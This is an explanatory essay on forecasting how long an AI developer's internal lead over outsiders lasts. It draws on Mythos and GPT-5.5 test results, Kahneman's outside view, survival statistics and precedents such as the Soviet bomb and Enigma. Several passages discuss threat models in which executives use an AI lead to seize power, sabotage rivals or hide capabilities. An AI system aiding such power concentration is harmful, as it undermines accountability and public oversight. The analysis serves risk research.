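# Choosing the reference class for forecasting how long an insider AI advantage lasts

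## What is being forecast, and why the choice of precedent matters

An insider AI advantage is the edge that people have when they can use an AI system that outsiders cannot yet use or match. The companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, routinely use a new model internally while they are still testing it. They sell access later, or only to a few customers, or not at all. Forecasters usually estimate how long the edge will last by looking at past advantages, and their estimates range from weeks to decades depending on which ones they choose.

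Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a well-dated example. According to its *System Card* (2026), staff got an early version for internal use on 24 February 2026. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April, the company announced that it would not make the model generally available, and gave access only to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, for defensive security work. During the six weeks between those dates, the only people outside Anthropic who had the model were some external testers.

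What insiders gain from such a period is harder to determine. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes a post by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, calling the model GPT-6 Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" during the time before its general release. Sottiaux added that the productivity gain had brought some plans forward by about six months. That estimate comes from an interested party, though some figures OpenAI has published also suggest a productivity gain. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were running 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. It also warns that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as such counts.

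The gap between unreleased and public models may be widening. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, citing more than two dozen sources. Mills also reported that an Anthropic mathematician had just used one of these models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that staff were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and keep them for internal use.

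The best-developed account of why the duration matters concerns political power. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that if everyone had AI that surpassed top human experts at hacking, weapons design and political strategy, different actors could keep each other in check. If only a few executives or officials had it, they could use it to seize a state, and the longer they had it alone, the more time they would have to prepare. With a big enough lead, they could extend it by buying up chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them. Once AI speeds up AI research, a delay of a few months between internal use and release could mean an enormous difference in capability. The paper stresses that its argument depends on AI systems well beyond those of 2025.

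### Three endings

A forecast of how long an insider advantage lasts needs a definite ending, and people who argue about these advantages often have different endings in mind. The advantage may end when a rival developer matches the capability, when the public gets it, or when it stops giving the holder leverage, meaning what the holder can get others to do, or take from them, because of the advantage. Within months, the Mythos advantage had ended in at least one of these senses but not in all of them.

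The match by a rival seemed to come first. On 30 April Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts. Mythos had completed it in 3 of 10, and no earlier model had completed it. The result is usually read as a match, as in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. On that reading, OpenAI's catch-up time, meaning the time from when the holder first has a capability to when a named outsider has an equal one, was about nine weeks from Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos, or three weeks from the announcement.

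Later tests cast doubt on whether GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos. AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos, a later snapshot of the same model, which completed the simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The institute's later figure for GPT-5.5 on the same network was 3 of 10. With so few attempts, that difference could be luck. Better evidence of a real difference is that the newer checkpoint also got through a second network, which had defeated every earlier model, in 3 of 10 attempts. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by the research group Epoch AI, combined the models' scores on cyber tests into one index and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, compared with two to three months for GPT-5.5. It attributed part of the confusion to the existence of two versions of Mythos, an early internal one and a much stronger one from April. The starting date of the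 insider advantage is therefore also open to dispute, because Anthropic's staff had a different version in February from the one its partners got.

The start of public access is also ambiguous. Willison (2026) pointed out on the day of the institute's report that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already on general sale, so the public got a rough equal from a competitor before Anthropic released a public version. That version, Fable 5, followed on 9 June, fifteen weeks after the first internal use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes safeguards that stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure with it or asking about sensitive biology. The full-strength Mythos 5 came out at the same time, and *Behold Mythos!* describes the two as identical apart from Fable's limits. Ordinary customers therefore had the model in June, but without the capability that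 had made Anthropic hold it back.

In a stricter sense, public access requires an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, so that no company can block particular uses. When Mythos appeared, Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor guessed, in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, that defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up. His guess is compatible with the nine-week figure for OpenAI because the two concern different outsiders.

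Leverage can end earlier than either of these. A model that finds flaws in software is less useful against that software once its maintainers have fixed them, which is why they were given Mythos. Leverage can also end much later. A holder who uses a two-month lead to take a market, or to copy data that cannot be recovered, keeps the gains after everyone else has caught up. Liberty raises the most important version of this worry: whether a private lead "compounds faster than it diffuses". If staff use each unreleased model to build its successor, releasing the old model does not close the gap. Days after Astra's release, OpenAI published a mathematical result from a model it called significantly more capable than Astra. Liberty concedes that Astra may have had no part in building that model. Still, customers who had just caught up with one generation were already behind the next. A forecast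 for a single model could therefore be accurate and still miss an advantage that never lapsed.

### Inside view and outside view

Once forecasters have defined what counts as the end of the advantage, they can take the inside view and model the causes at work in the case itself, such as how many rivals are close, how much computing power they have and how quickly ideas leak. Or they can take the outside view, setting those details aside and looking at how long similar past cases lasted. Those past cases are called the reference class.

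The distinction comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and from a project that embarrassed Kahneman. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of Friday meetings, they had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that everyone then privately wrote down how long they thought a finished draft would take. The guesses clustered around two years and ranged from one and a half to two and a half.

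Kahneman next asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox replied that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated this team slightly below average. Fox had known all of this when he wrote down his own guess, which fell well within the group's optimistic range, but he had not connected the two. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later, but nobody ever used it.

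The team's own estimate failed badly because they had extrapolated from the chapters already written, which were the easy ones, and left no room for unforeseen events such as divorces, illnesses and trouble with ministries. Although each such event was improbable, at least one was nearly certain to happen. Other teams' records already included the effects of unforeseen troubles, so a forecaster who used those records did not have to imagine each one. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) conclude more generally in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers tend to treat their problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

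The story illustrates the outside view but proves little. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures in this instance a fluke and defends the outside view on general grounds, saying it gives a rough idea of the right answer "if the reference class is properly chosen". The method produces a baseline, the prediction one would make knowing only the category, which the forecaster should then adjust for whatever is known about the particular case. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes that some writers use "outside view" to mean deferring to other people's opinions or seeing oneself from a third-person standpoint, and that Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in 2021 to drop the term for this reason. Only the original sense, a forecast from the outcomes of similar cases, gives an estimate of how long something will last.

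### The reference class problem

Fox had an obvious reference class, teams that write a new curriculum from scratch, and knew its members. An insider AI advantage has no such obvious class. Anthropic's lead with Mythos was at once a lead in something close to a weapon, a private stock of software flaws, a trade secret, a head start in a market, and one more release in a fast-moving industry. Each description points to a different set of precedents, and typical durations differ greatly between the sets.

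Philosophers have known about the general difficulty since the nineteenth century. John Venn observed in *The Logic of Chance* that any individual has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. He gave the example of estimating the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. Fifty-year-old Englishmen and people with tuberculosis die at different rates, and nothing about Smith shows which rate applies to him. Hans Reichenbach, who gave the problem its modern form in the twentieth century, proposed a working rule of using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

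The rule of using the narrowest class with enough records is of limited help for AI. The narrowest class is leads among AI developers, and its records are recent and fairly plentiful. But narrowing a class only helps if the forecaster narrows it on the features that matter. If AI does most of the research that builds the next AI in the coming case, past model releases may lack the feature that would decide how long the advantage lasts. Adding that feature to the definition leaves almost no cases. Widening the class to include weapons or steam engines adds cases, but they are less similar to the one being forecast.

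Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that a forecast still needs a reference class when it is treated as a statement of personal confidence. He finds versions of the problem in the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist accounts of probability, though it was usually thought to trouble only frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens in a class of cases. Someone who feels 70% sure that a lead will be gone within a year still has to explain why they chose that number, and the explanation will depend on some cases rather than others.

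Better statistics won't settle the choice of reference class either. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, a recent paper in the philosophy of science, argues that purely statistical tools can keep the problem small for someone who makes a great many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. The tools can therefore help an insurer with a million policyholders, but they can't solve the problem for a government that wants to know how long one company will stay ahead.

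The remaining option is to use several reference classes and see whether they agree. Kahneman recommended this in a 2023 interview excerpted by Conversable Economist, saying that Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford specialist in the method, would probably advise it. His example was a new film by an established director, which could be compared with the director's other films or with other films of the same genre. If the classes roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right. If they differ, and for insider AI advantages they differ greatly, "you need to do some more thinking".

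### Hazard, median and censoring

Comparing durations across classes takes a little mathematics. The hazard rate, written *h*, is the chance per unit of time that an advantage which has lasted so far ends now. If *h* is constant, the share of advantages still standing after a time *t* is e^(−*ht*). The median duration is the time at which that share has fallen to one half:

e^(−*ht*) = 1/2, so *t* = ln 2 / *h* ≈ 0.69 / *h*

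At a hazard of 50% a year, the median duration is 0.69 / 0.5, or 1.39 years (about 17 months). The mean is longer, at 1/*h* or two years, because a few advantages last a long time. About 8% would last more than five years. That 8% may matter more than the median to someone worried about coups.

At a hazard of 50% a year, about 39% of advantages end in the first twelve months, rather than half, because the rate applies continuously to a shrinking pool of survivors. A constant hazard also makes age irrelevant, so an advantage that has already lasted three years has the same median time remaining, 17 months, as a new one. This assumption is convenient but often false. A patent's hazard jumps on the day it expires, and the hazard for a lead that rests on a single undiscovered idea may rise each year as more people work on the subject.

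Censoring is the other complication. A case is censored when nobody has yet observed its end, so only its minimum duration is known. In an invented example, three advantages ended after 6, 12 and 18 months, and a fourth is still going after five years. A forecaster who drops the unfinished case has three endings in three years of exposure, a hazard of 100% a year and a median of about 8 months. A forecaster who keeps it has three endings in eight years of exposure, a hazard of 37.5% a year and a median of about 22 months, more than twice as long.

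Fox's answer illustrates a related error. Anyone who surveyed only finished textbooks would have found that they took seven to ten years and missed the 40% of teams that never produced one. The gap in the record is worse for secret advantages, because a lead that outsiders never learned of appears in no dataset, not even as an unfinished case. Forethought points out that leaders of an AI project might be able to conceal how capable their internal models are.

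### The candidate classes

The classes below differ in how long an advantage typically lasts and in which event usually marks its end in the records. A duration from trading measures the time until the profit is lost, while one from weapons measures the time until a rival has an equal weapon.

| Reference class | Ending that the records usually capture | Order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear monopoly and other weapons leads | A rival state has an equal weapon | Years, sometimes decades |
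| Codebreaking and secret cryptography | Outsiders discover or learn the secret | Years to decades |
| Undisclosed software flaws | Someone else finds the flaw, or its maker fixes it | Months to years |
| Trading edges | The strategy stops paying | Months to years |
| Industrial monopolies | Rivals imitate the product or take the market | Years to decades |
| General-purpose technologies, such as steam power or electricity | Use spreads through most of the economy | Decades |
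| Leads among AI developers since 2023 | Another developer's model scores as well | Weeks to months |

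## The American nuclear monopoly and other weapons leads

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 16 July 1945, when it tested the first one in New Mexico, to 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. The catch-up time was four years, one month and thirteen days. Few advantages have such exact start and end dates, and the Americans worked unusually hard to predict when theirs would end. The historian Michael Gordin argues in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that their task was easier than predicting AI. They had one serious rival to watch and one technology to consider, which they already knew how to build. Nearly all of them still expected the monopoly to last longer than it did.

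### The forecasts

The bomb, unlike a broken cipher, was public knowledge once it had destroyed Hiroshima, so generals, scientists, senators and journalists all forecast when the American monopoly would end. Among the forecasters in the table below, General Leslie Groves had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Leo Szilard, Hans Bethe, Frederick Seitz, Arthur Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer were physicists, and Compton and Oppenheimer had directed major laboratories within the project. The individuals' forecasts were collected by Gordin, and the CIA's come from *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) by Steury, a historian on the agency's staff.

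| Date | Forecaster | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb | Grounds or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September 1945 | Groves, at the War Department | Three years for the science; for the industry, five with a major effort or seven to ten at a peacetime pace | Efficient administration and access to German scientists |
| 9 October 1945 | Groves, to the House | 5 to 20 years | Depends how "all-out" the effort is and how far it neglects secrecy |
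| 18 October 1945 | Szilard, to the House | Perhaps six years (1951) | Physicists' respect for their Soviet colleagues |
| 29 November 1945 | Groves, to the Senate | 15 to 20 years, more likely 20 | Complete secrecy; poor Soviet industry and engineers |
| 1946 | Bethe and Seitz | Five years (1951) | Incentives, talent, technology, starting point and access to uranium |
| 31 October 1946 | CIA, in a report numbered ORE 3/1 | Between 1950 and 1953 | Soviet and captured German capabilities, read through American experience |
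| 15 December 1947 | CIA | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 | Shortage of uranium; Western export controls |
| 14 April 1948 | Oppenheimer, in a letter | Not "for a long time to come" | A personal belief, with a caution about such predictions |
| 1 May 1948 | Compton, to a reporter | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps not before 1970 | A personal impression |
| 1 July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | Shortage of uranium; Western export controls |
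| 24 August 1949 | CIA | The same | Low-grade ore, in use on an unknown scale |

Groves attached different conditions to his two estimates, which appear to double from ten years to twenty in nine weeks. For the September range he assumed a peacetime pace, and for the November one he assumed that the Soviets would work in complete secrecy, which he thought would slow them down.

Some of Groves's confidence came from industry. According to Houghton's *(W)Archives* (2014), he began in May 1945 to ask American companies how long the Soviets would need to build plants like theirs. An official at DuPont, which had built the Hanford plant that made material for the bomb, replied that they would not "live long enough to build one of these things". At a government committee on 1 June, DuPont's president said the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build such a plant, if they already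 had the basic plans. A vice president of Union Carbide thought they would need at least ten years to build one like the Tennessee plant that separated uranium by gas diffusion. By June 1948 Groves was telling magazine readers that the Soviet Union could not build a bomb within a decade even if America had sent it complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered.

The CIA's first range began only about four months after the first Soviet test. Its analysts revisited the question regularly over almost three years and mostly leaned further towards 1953. Steury concludes that the projections became more precise and less accurate. Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues, in *Book Review Roundtable*, cite another CIA estimate, from 1 July 1949, that ruled out a Soviet bomb before mid-1951. The last report to give mid-1953 as the most probable date went out five days before the test.

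### Why the estimates were too long

The CIA had very little information from inside the Soviet Union, so its analysts concentrated on uranium, which they thought they could measure. Britain and the United States had created the Combined Development Trust to control the supply, and by Gordin's account it held 97% of the world's known uranium. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had only poor ore. Steury confirms that much of it contained as little as 1–2% uranium, while the best American supplies contained at least 50%. But by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals, and Western analysts had no direct evidence that these existed.

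They did have indirect evidence from a chemical works at Bitterfeld in eastern Germany. An engineer there reported in December 1946 that the plant had begun to make very pure calcium, and by mid-January it was shipping 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union. American output was three to five tons a year. Pure calcium can be used to separate uranium metal from its ore, and only a nuclear use could account for such a quantity. The shipments implied that the Soviets might be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

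In June 1947 the CIA's analysts wrote that the calcium seemed to point to two large plutonium reactors. But they reasoned that known Soviet ore could not support a project of that size, and concluded that the programme was going badly. They should have treated the calcium as evidence that the surveys had missed some ore. The forecast did not change even after the source at Bitterfeld supplied shipping papers later that year for three railway wagons bound for a uranium works near Moscow, and the CIA's own tests showed that the calcium was suitable for making uranium.

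The estimates did not account for espionage at all. The Soviet Union had several well-placed agents inside the Manhattan Project, who passed on significant details. Groves knew more about this than anyone but, according to Gordin, seems not to have considered it. In July 1950, almost a year after the Soviet test, the CIA still believed that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from espionage.

The American timetable was also a poor guide because the Americans started without knowing whether a bomb would work. The Soviets knew that it would, which Steury calls an incalculable advantage, and they could read the official account of the project that the US government published in 1945.

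Groves's last big mistake was to underestimate how much the Soviet state would sacrifice to build the bomb. He had named the right obstacles. Gordin finds that the shortage of uranium, the ruined industry and the competing needs of civilians slowed the Soviet project most. But Stalin could divert the economy to the bomb while an impoverished population went without, and could strip central and eastern Europe of the chemical plant he needed. In October 1945 Groves estimated that an all-out effort would take five years, which was only about a year too long, but he then gave most weight to the case in which the Soviets did not make one.

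Historians disagree about whether better organisation would have helped. In *The Principal Uncertainty*, Houghton (2013) blames the postwar break-up of the central unit that had correctly judged Germany's bomb programme. He adds that many later estimates used only American and German experience and no information from the Soviet Union. The reviewers in Jackson and colleagues' roundtable reply that the Americans learned the truth about Germany by invading it and questioning its scientists, which they could not do in the Soviet Union. Two of the reviewers put more blame on the exclusion of scientists from government after the war. On any of these accounts, the analysts lacked information and relied on their own country's history instead.

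### Insiders' guesses and the elastic "five years"

Gordin notes that people with more access to secret information tended to give longer estimates of how long the monopoly would last. Those with less access gave shorter estimates, which were closer to the truth but still mostly too long. Groves, the only person who knew every part of the project, went as high as twenty years. William Laurence, a journalist who had reported on the project from inside, estimated in 1948 that the monopoly would last four more years, until 1952. Arthur Vandenberg, a senior Republican senator, first guessed two years, then no more than five.

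The pattern is loose. Bethe had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, yet he and Seitz predicted 1951. But there are plausible reasons for the pattern. Engineers who had built the plants knew how hard that had been and assumed it would be harder still for a poorer country. Groves also knew about the secret uranium monopoly. The monopoly was real and did delay the Soviets, but knowing about it made him too confident. The physicists were partly right by accident. They correctly judged that Soviet scientists could solve the physics, but physics did not hold the project up.

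Gordin sees similar conditions in AI, where companies rather than armies keep the secrets. Staff at a leading developer know how much time and how many failed experiments their latest model took. They know much less about their rivals' progress, so they could overestimate their lead, as Groves did.

Gordin also found that people repeatedly said "five years" but meant different things by it. Some may have meant the time until the Soviets understood how to make a bomb, and others the time until they had a working reactor, a first test, a stockpile or a bomber that could reach America. Most did not specify. Their agreement on the number looked reassuring, but their reasons for it differed and sometimes contradicted each other.

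The starting point of the five-year forecasts also moved. People who said five years in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. In September 1948 the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet bomb, five years after the first American bombs, and mid-1953 as the probable date, five years after the estimate. Repeating the same figure every year would make sense if the yearly chance of success (the hazard rate) were constant, because the expected time remaining would then never shrink. But a weapons programme accumulates ore, plants and trained people, so its chance of success in the next year should rise and the forecast of time remaining should fall.

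### A forecast from a single precedent

A much cruder method would have done better than almost all of these forecasts. A forecaster could have ignored everything known about Soviet ore, industry and engineers, and assumed that the Soviets would begin in earnest in August 1945 and take about 3.5 years, as the Manhattan Project had. That gives February 1949, which was about six months too early, while the CIA's most probable date was almost four years too late.

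The CIA came close to making this calculation. In the June 1947 report that discounted the calcium, its analysts guessed that the Soviets had at most a small experimental reactor, as the Americans had in December 1942. They calculated that if Soviet work continued at the American rate, a bomb would follow in January 1950, four months after the actual date. But they presented this as a worst case, the "absolute lower limit", and still treated 1953 as more likely.

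Luck may explain why the outside view would have beaten the experts, since the reference class had only two members in 1945. The Americans had built a bomb in 3.5 years, and the Germans had tried and failed. With one success and one failure, a forecaster could not tell how much build times vary, and one who counted both cases might have put even odds on the Soviets never succeeding.

The rule's single success was an extreme case, though nobody could have known it then. Gordin notes that no country has since built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did, and the rule worked for the only country that came close to that speed. The rule also gives early 1949 for Britain, which had taken part in the project, but Britain's first test came in 1952. France followed in 1960 and China in 1964.

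The answer also depends on the start date. Soviet physicists had begun work by the middle of the war, and counting 3.5 years from 1943 predicts a bomb in 1946 or 1947, which is less accurate than several of the experts' guesses. Compared with the American project, the Soviet one had much worse ore and a ruined economy, but it also had stolen designs and the knowledge that a bomb was possible. These differences roughly cancelled out, but a forecaster could not have counted on that. The American time is easier to defend as a rough minimum for a determined rival, and a government that had planned around it would have been ready by 1949.

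### How much leverage the monopoly gave

The monopoly gave the United States less leverage than its length might suggest. Even in 1948 the country had fewer than 100 bombs, with yields of around 20 kilotons, and slow bombers would have had to carry them past new jet fighters. Stalin rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, the main American attempt to trade the monopoly for something lasting. The plan would have given an international agency control of uranium mining and nuclear technology, and barred great powers from vetoing penalties for breaking the rules.

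Scholars differ on whether the bomb restrained the Soviet Union. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) cites both sides. Gordin argues that American advocates of a first strike made little progress, mostly because the armed forces doubted that they had enough troops, planes and bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. In the historian Marc Trachtenberg's account, the Soviet Union took care before 1949 not to provoke the United States into war, even as it tightened its hold on eastern Europe. He sees it as much more aggressive once it had its own bomb, and in 1950 it approved and supplied North Korea's invasion of the South.

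Bas and Coe add that forecasts of how long the monopoly would last may themselves have affected how the United States used it. In their model, one state has a new weapon and its rival may get it in any period with probability λ, which is the hazard rate of the advantage. The holder's chance of winning a war is *p*₁₀ while it alone has the weapon and *p*₁₁ once both do. The temptation to attack first grows with

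λ(*p*₁₀ − *p*₁₁)

compared with what a war would cost the two sides in each period. Suppose, to take invented figures, that sole possession raises the holder's chance of winning from 50% to 80%. If the rival has a 5% chance of getting the weapon in the next year, waiting costs the holder an expected 1.5 percentage points. If the chance is 50%, waiting costs 15 points.

American officials thought that λ was low until about 1951 and would rise after that. They therefore had little reason to fight a war, or even to prepare for one, in the late 1940s. When they rearmed, after the Soviet test and the outbreak of the Korean War, it took them only two years. On this account, the weakness that limited American leverage resulted partly from overestimating how long the monopoly would last. Bas and Coe acknowledge that their model cannot show whether the forecasts mattered more than the cost of a war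 or moral objections to one.

The Musket Wars in New Zealand are a contrasting case. In the early nineteenth century, northern Māori tribes got firearms from European ships before the southern tribes did. They expected the southern tribes to have them soon, because the ships would look for new places to trade. Bas and Coe argue that this expectation was why the northern tribes attacked while their advantage lasted. The fighting went on for almost thirty years and, by some estimates, reduced the Māori population by more than a quarter. A lead that its holder expects to be short can therefore be more dangerous than one that seems secure. This matters for the worry that a small group might use an AI lead to seize power.

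### Whether four years was typical

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised this question in *Superintelligence* (2014) while discussing whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to dominate the world. The book lists six technologies that the superpowers raced to acquire in the twentieth century, with the approximate gap between the first and second countries to get each one. The last column below uses his dates for the third country.

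| Technology | First | Months until the other superpower had it | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | 49 | Britain, 1952 |
| Fusion (hydrogen) bomb | United States, 1952 | 36 | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | 4 | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | 1 | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | 4 | Britain, 1968 |
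| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | 60 | Britain, 1979 |

Bostrom concludes that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical of such projects. The nuclear monopoly was long by that standard, and the second longest of the six gaps. Three of the gaps lasted four months or less and the other three lasted at least three years, so the median of 20 months is not close to any of them.

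Both superpowers were already close to finishing when one of them succeeded, so the short gaps measure how far one was ahead of the other. They are too short to be the time needed to copy a rival's work, since a space rocket cannot be built in four months. The fission bomb was different because the Soviet Union began its full effort only after the Americans had succeeded. For a forecast about AI, it therefore matters whether rivals are already building something similar when a developer gets a new capability, or have to start afterwards.

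The lag also depends on who has to catch up and what counts as a match. Even the third country, usually a rich ally of the United States, took between five and nine years in five of the cases and 42 years in the other. The 36-month lag for the hydrogen bomb runs to November 1955, when the Soviet Union tested a two-stage design like the American one. If its less powerful device of August 1953 counts, the lag is nine months.

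The six examples were picked by one author rather than sampled, and in all six both superpowers ended up with the technology. A crewed Moon landing, which the United States achieved in 1969 and the Soviet Union never did, would have been a seventh case, in which the lead never ended. Leaving out such cases makes leads look shorter than they are, just as a survey of only finished textbooks would have misled Kahneman's team.

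Bostrom also warns that the same gap in time can mean very different gaps in capability. He imagines two AI projects six months apart. Each needs nine months to go from human level to the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself. Progress then speeds up, and the AI becomes far superhuman in three more months. The leader gets there three months before its rival's progress speeds up. A six-month lead, short by the standards of the table, could then be decisive.

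The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed this in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on the book. Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread, because a small group with an advantage still does less research than the rest of the world and usually earns more by selling its technology than by hoarding it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. The two agree on how leads have usually ended, so a table of past races cannot settle their disagreement about whether AI would break the pattern.

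### Two centuries of guns, tanks and aircraft

A much larger reference class comes from *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025), which records when each state first used each of 29 kinds of weapon, from the flintlock musket to the armed drone. A state's adoption lag is the number of years between the first adoption by any state and its own. France adopted recoil-absorbing artillery in 1898 and Germany in 1904, so Germany's lag was six years. The average lag was between five and ten years for the leading military powers (western Europe, Russia and the United States), and many other countries took decades.

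These averages are longer than most of Bostrom's gaps, partly because they measure how long a typical leading power took to adopt a weapon once any country had it, rather than how long the first country was the only one with it. That second period was often shorter. Britain first used tanks in battle in 1916, followed by France in 1917 and Germany in 1918. Germany and Britain both introduced jet fighters in 1944. States could also buy weapons from abroad, so a state that adopted a weapon could not necessarily make it.

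The breech-loading rifle spread slowly at first and then quickly. Soldiers could reload it lying down and fire it three to five times as fast as older guns. Prussia began to issue it to troops in 1848, but for years only a few of its allies followed. Other countries took notice after Prussia used it to defeat Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866, and by 1870 all but a few states had it. The design had been in open use all along, but rivals lacked proof that it mattered. Hiroshima gave the Soviet Union that proof about the atomic bomb within weeks of the first test. Publicly demonstrating an AI model could likewise shorten its developer's lead.

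States under threat also tend to adopt weapons sooner. Hariri and Wingender estimate that states at war within ten years of a weapon's first use adopted it about 2.5 years sooner than they otherwise would have. States with a neighbour that had adopted the weapon in those ten years did so about 3.2 years sooner. The estimates control for lasting differences between countries, such as wealth. They are correlations, but they fit the Soviet case, in which a frightened rival moved faster than one would expect from its economy.

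The data also suggest that leads in ordinary weapons helped attackers win. In 103 wars between states, the attacker won 89% of the time when it had more advanced arms and 50% when it had less advanced ones. The gap of 39 percentage points falls to between 22 and 34 when Hariri and Wingender allow for other strengths, such as population and industry.

The dataset has two limitations for forecasting AI. It leaves out nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and all naval weapons, which are the weapons the great powers competed over hardest. Also, some states have never adopted some of the weapons, so many of the lags have no end date. Hariri and Wingender count those lags as fifty years when they map averages by country, which puts an arbitrary figure on an unknown duration. They drop them when they estimate what speeds adoption up, which makes the lags look shorter.

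### Whether modern weapons are harder to copy

If technology now spreads faster than it used to, old cases will make leads look too long. Bostrom thinks gaps have narrowed over the centuries. China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years, far longer than any twentieth-century secret lasted. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that for the most advanced weapons the trend has reversed. They argue that weapons have become so complex that a country behind the leader no longer saves much time or money by imitating it, and that this outweighs the effects of globalisation and better communications. Scholars of international relations have generally assumed that imitation saves both.

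Gilli and Gilli's evidence comes mainly from two rivalries. Before the First World War, Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, which had set a new standard in 1906. But China has struggled to match American stealth fighters, despite modern communications and cyber espionage, because it is difficult to make every part work with every other to very fine tolerances. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), they point out that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. They identify engines, aerospace software and stealth as Chinese weaknesses.

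Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, which means engineers learned it through experience and never wrote it down. In an article for War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." The F-22, the first American fighter of the stealth generation, entered service in 2005. By Gilli and Gilli's assessment, the American lead had not ended when they published, about thirteen years later. It should therefore be recorded as a censored case, already three times as long as the nuclear monopoly.

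Two rivalries are a small basis for a claim about a trend, and China's progress may look different with a later cut-off. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, warned that although the Soviet Union had never matched American military technology, China might. Schmid (2017), in *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, studied patents held by defence organisations and found that military inventions spread no more slowly than civilian ones. That result bears on Gilli and Gilli's argument only indirectly, because a patent is a published description, and the knowledge they have in mind is never written into one.

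Whether AI resembles a stealth fighter in this respect depends on what the outsider needs to copy. A thief who steals the file containing a trained model's parameters, and has enough suitable chips, can run the model at once without knowing how it was trained. A thief who steals the plans for a jet engine still has to build the engine. Training the next model is closer to building the engine, because it requires experience that the file does not contain. A rival could therefore close the gap with a single theft and fall behind again when the leader's next model is ready.

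## Codebreaking, secret cryptography and undisclosed software flaws

Some advantages depend on outsiders not knowing that they exist. The American lead in atomic weapons was different, because after Hiroshima the Soviet Union knew exactly what it had to match. A state that reads its enemy's messages will lose that ability if the enemy finds out and changes its ciphers. A hacker who knows of a flaw in a program can use it only until the program's maker fixes it. An AI developer with an unannounced model is in a similar position, because rivals can't respond to a capability they haven't heard of.

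Some of the recorded durations for hidden advantages are very long, but most of them measure how long the holder kept the secret. That can be several times longer than the period in which nobody else had the knowledge, because outsiders can make the same discovery without learning that someone made it before them.

### Enigma

The German armed forces used the Enigma machine to encipher much of their radio traffic in the Second World War. Marian Rejewski, a mathematician at Poland's cipher bureau, worked out the wiring of the German army's version in December 1932. Poland did not tell its allies until July 1939, about five weeks before Germany invaded. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park built on the Polish methods and began reading wartime Enigma messages in January 1940.

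The British called the resulting intelligence Ultra, and special units delivered it to a small number of senior commanders. The commanders were not supposed to act on it unless the enemy could attribute the action to another source. Before attacking a supply convoy in the Mediterranean, for example, the British would often send a reconnaissance aircraft for the convoy's crew to notice. German officers investigated suspicious losses several times and concluded that Enigma was still secure.

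These rules protected the advantage but made it less useful, since the Allies had to forgo some attacks that would have exposed it. Secrecy did not prevent interruptions, either. The Germans had not established that anyone was reading their traffic, but in February 1942 their navy added a fourth rotor to the machines on its Atlantic submarines, and Bletchley Park could not read the submarines' messages again until December.

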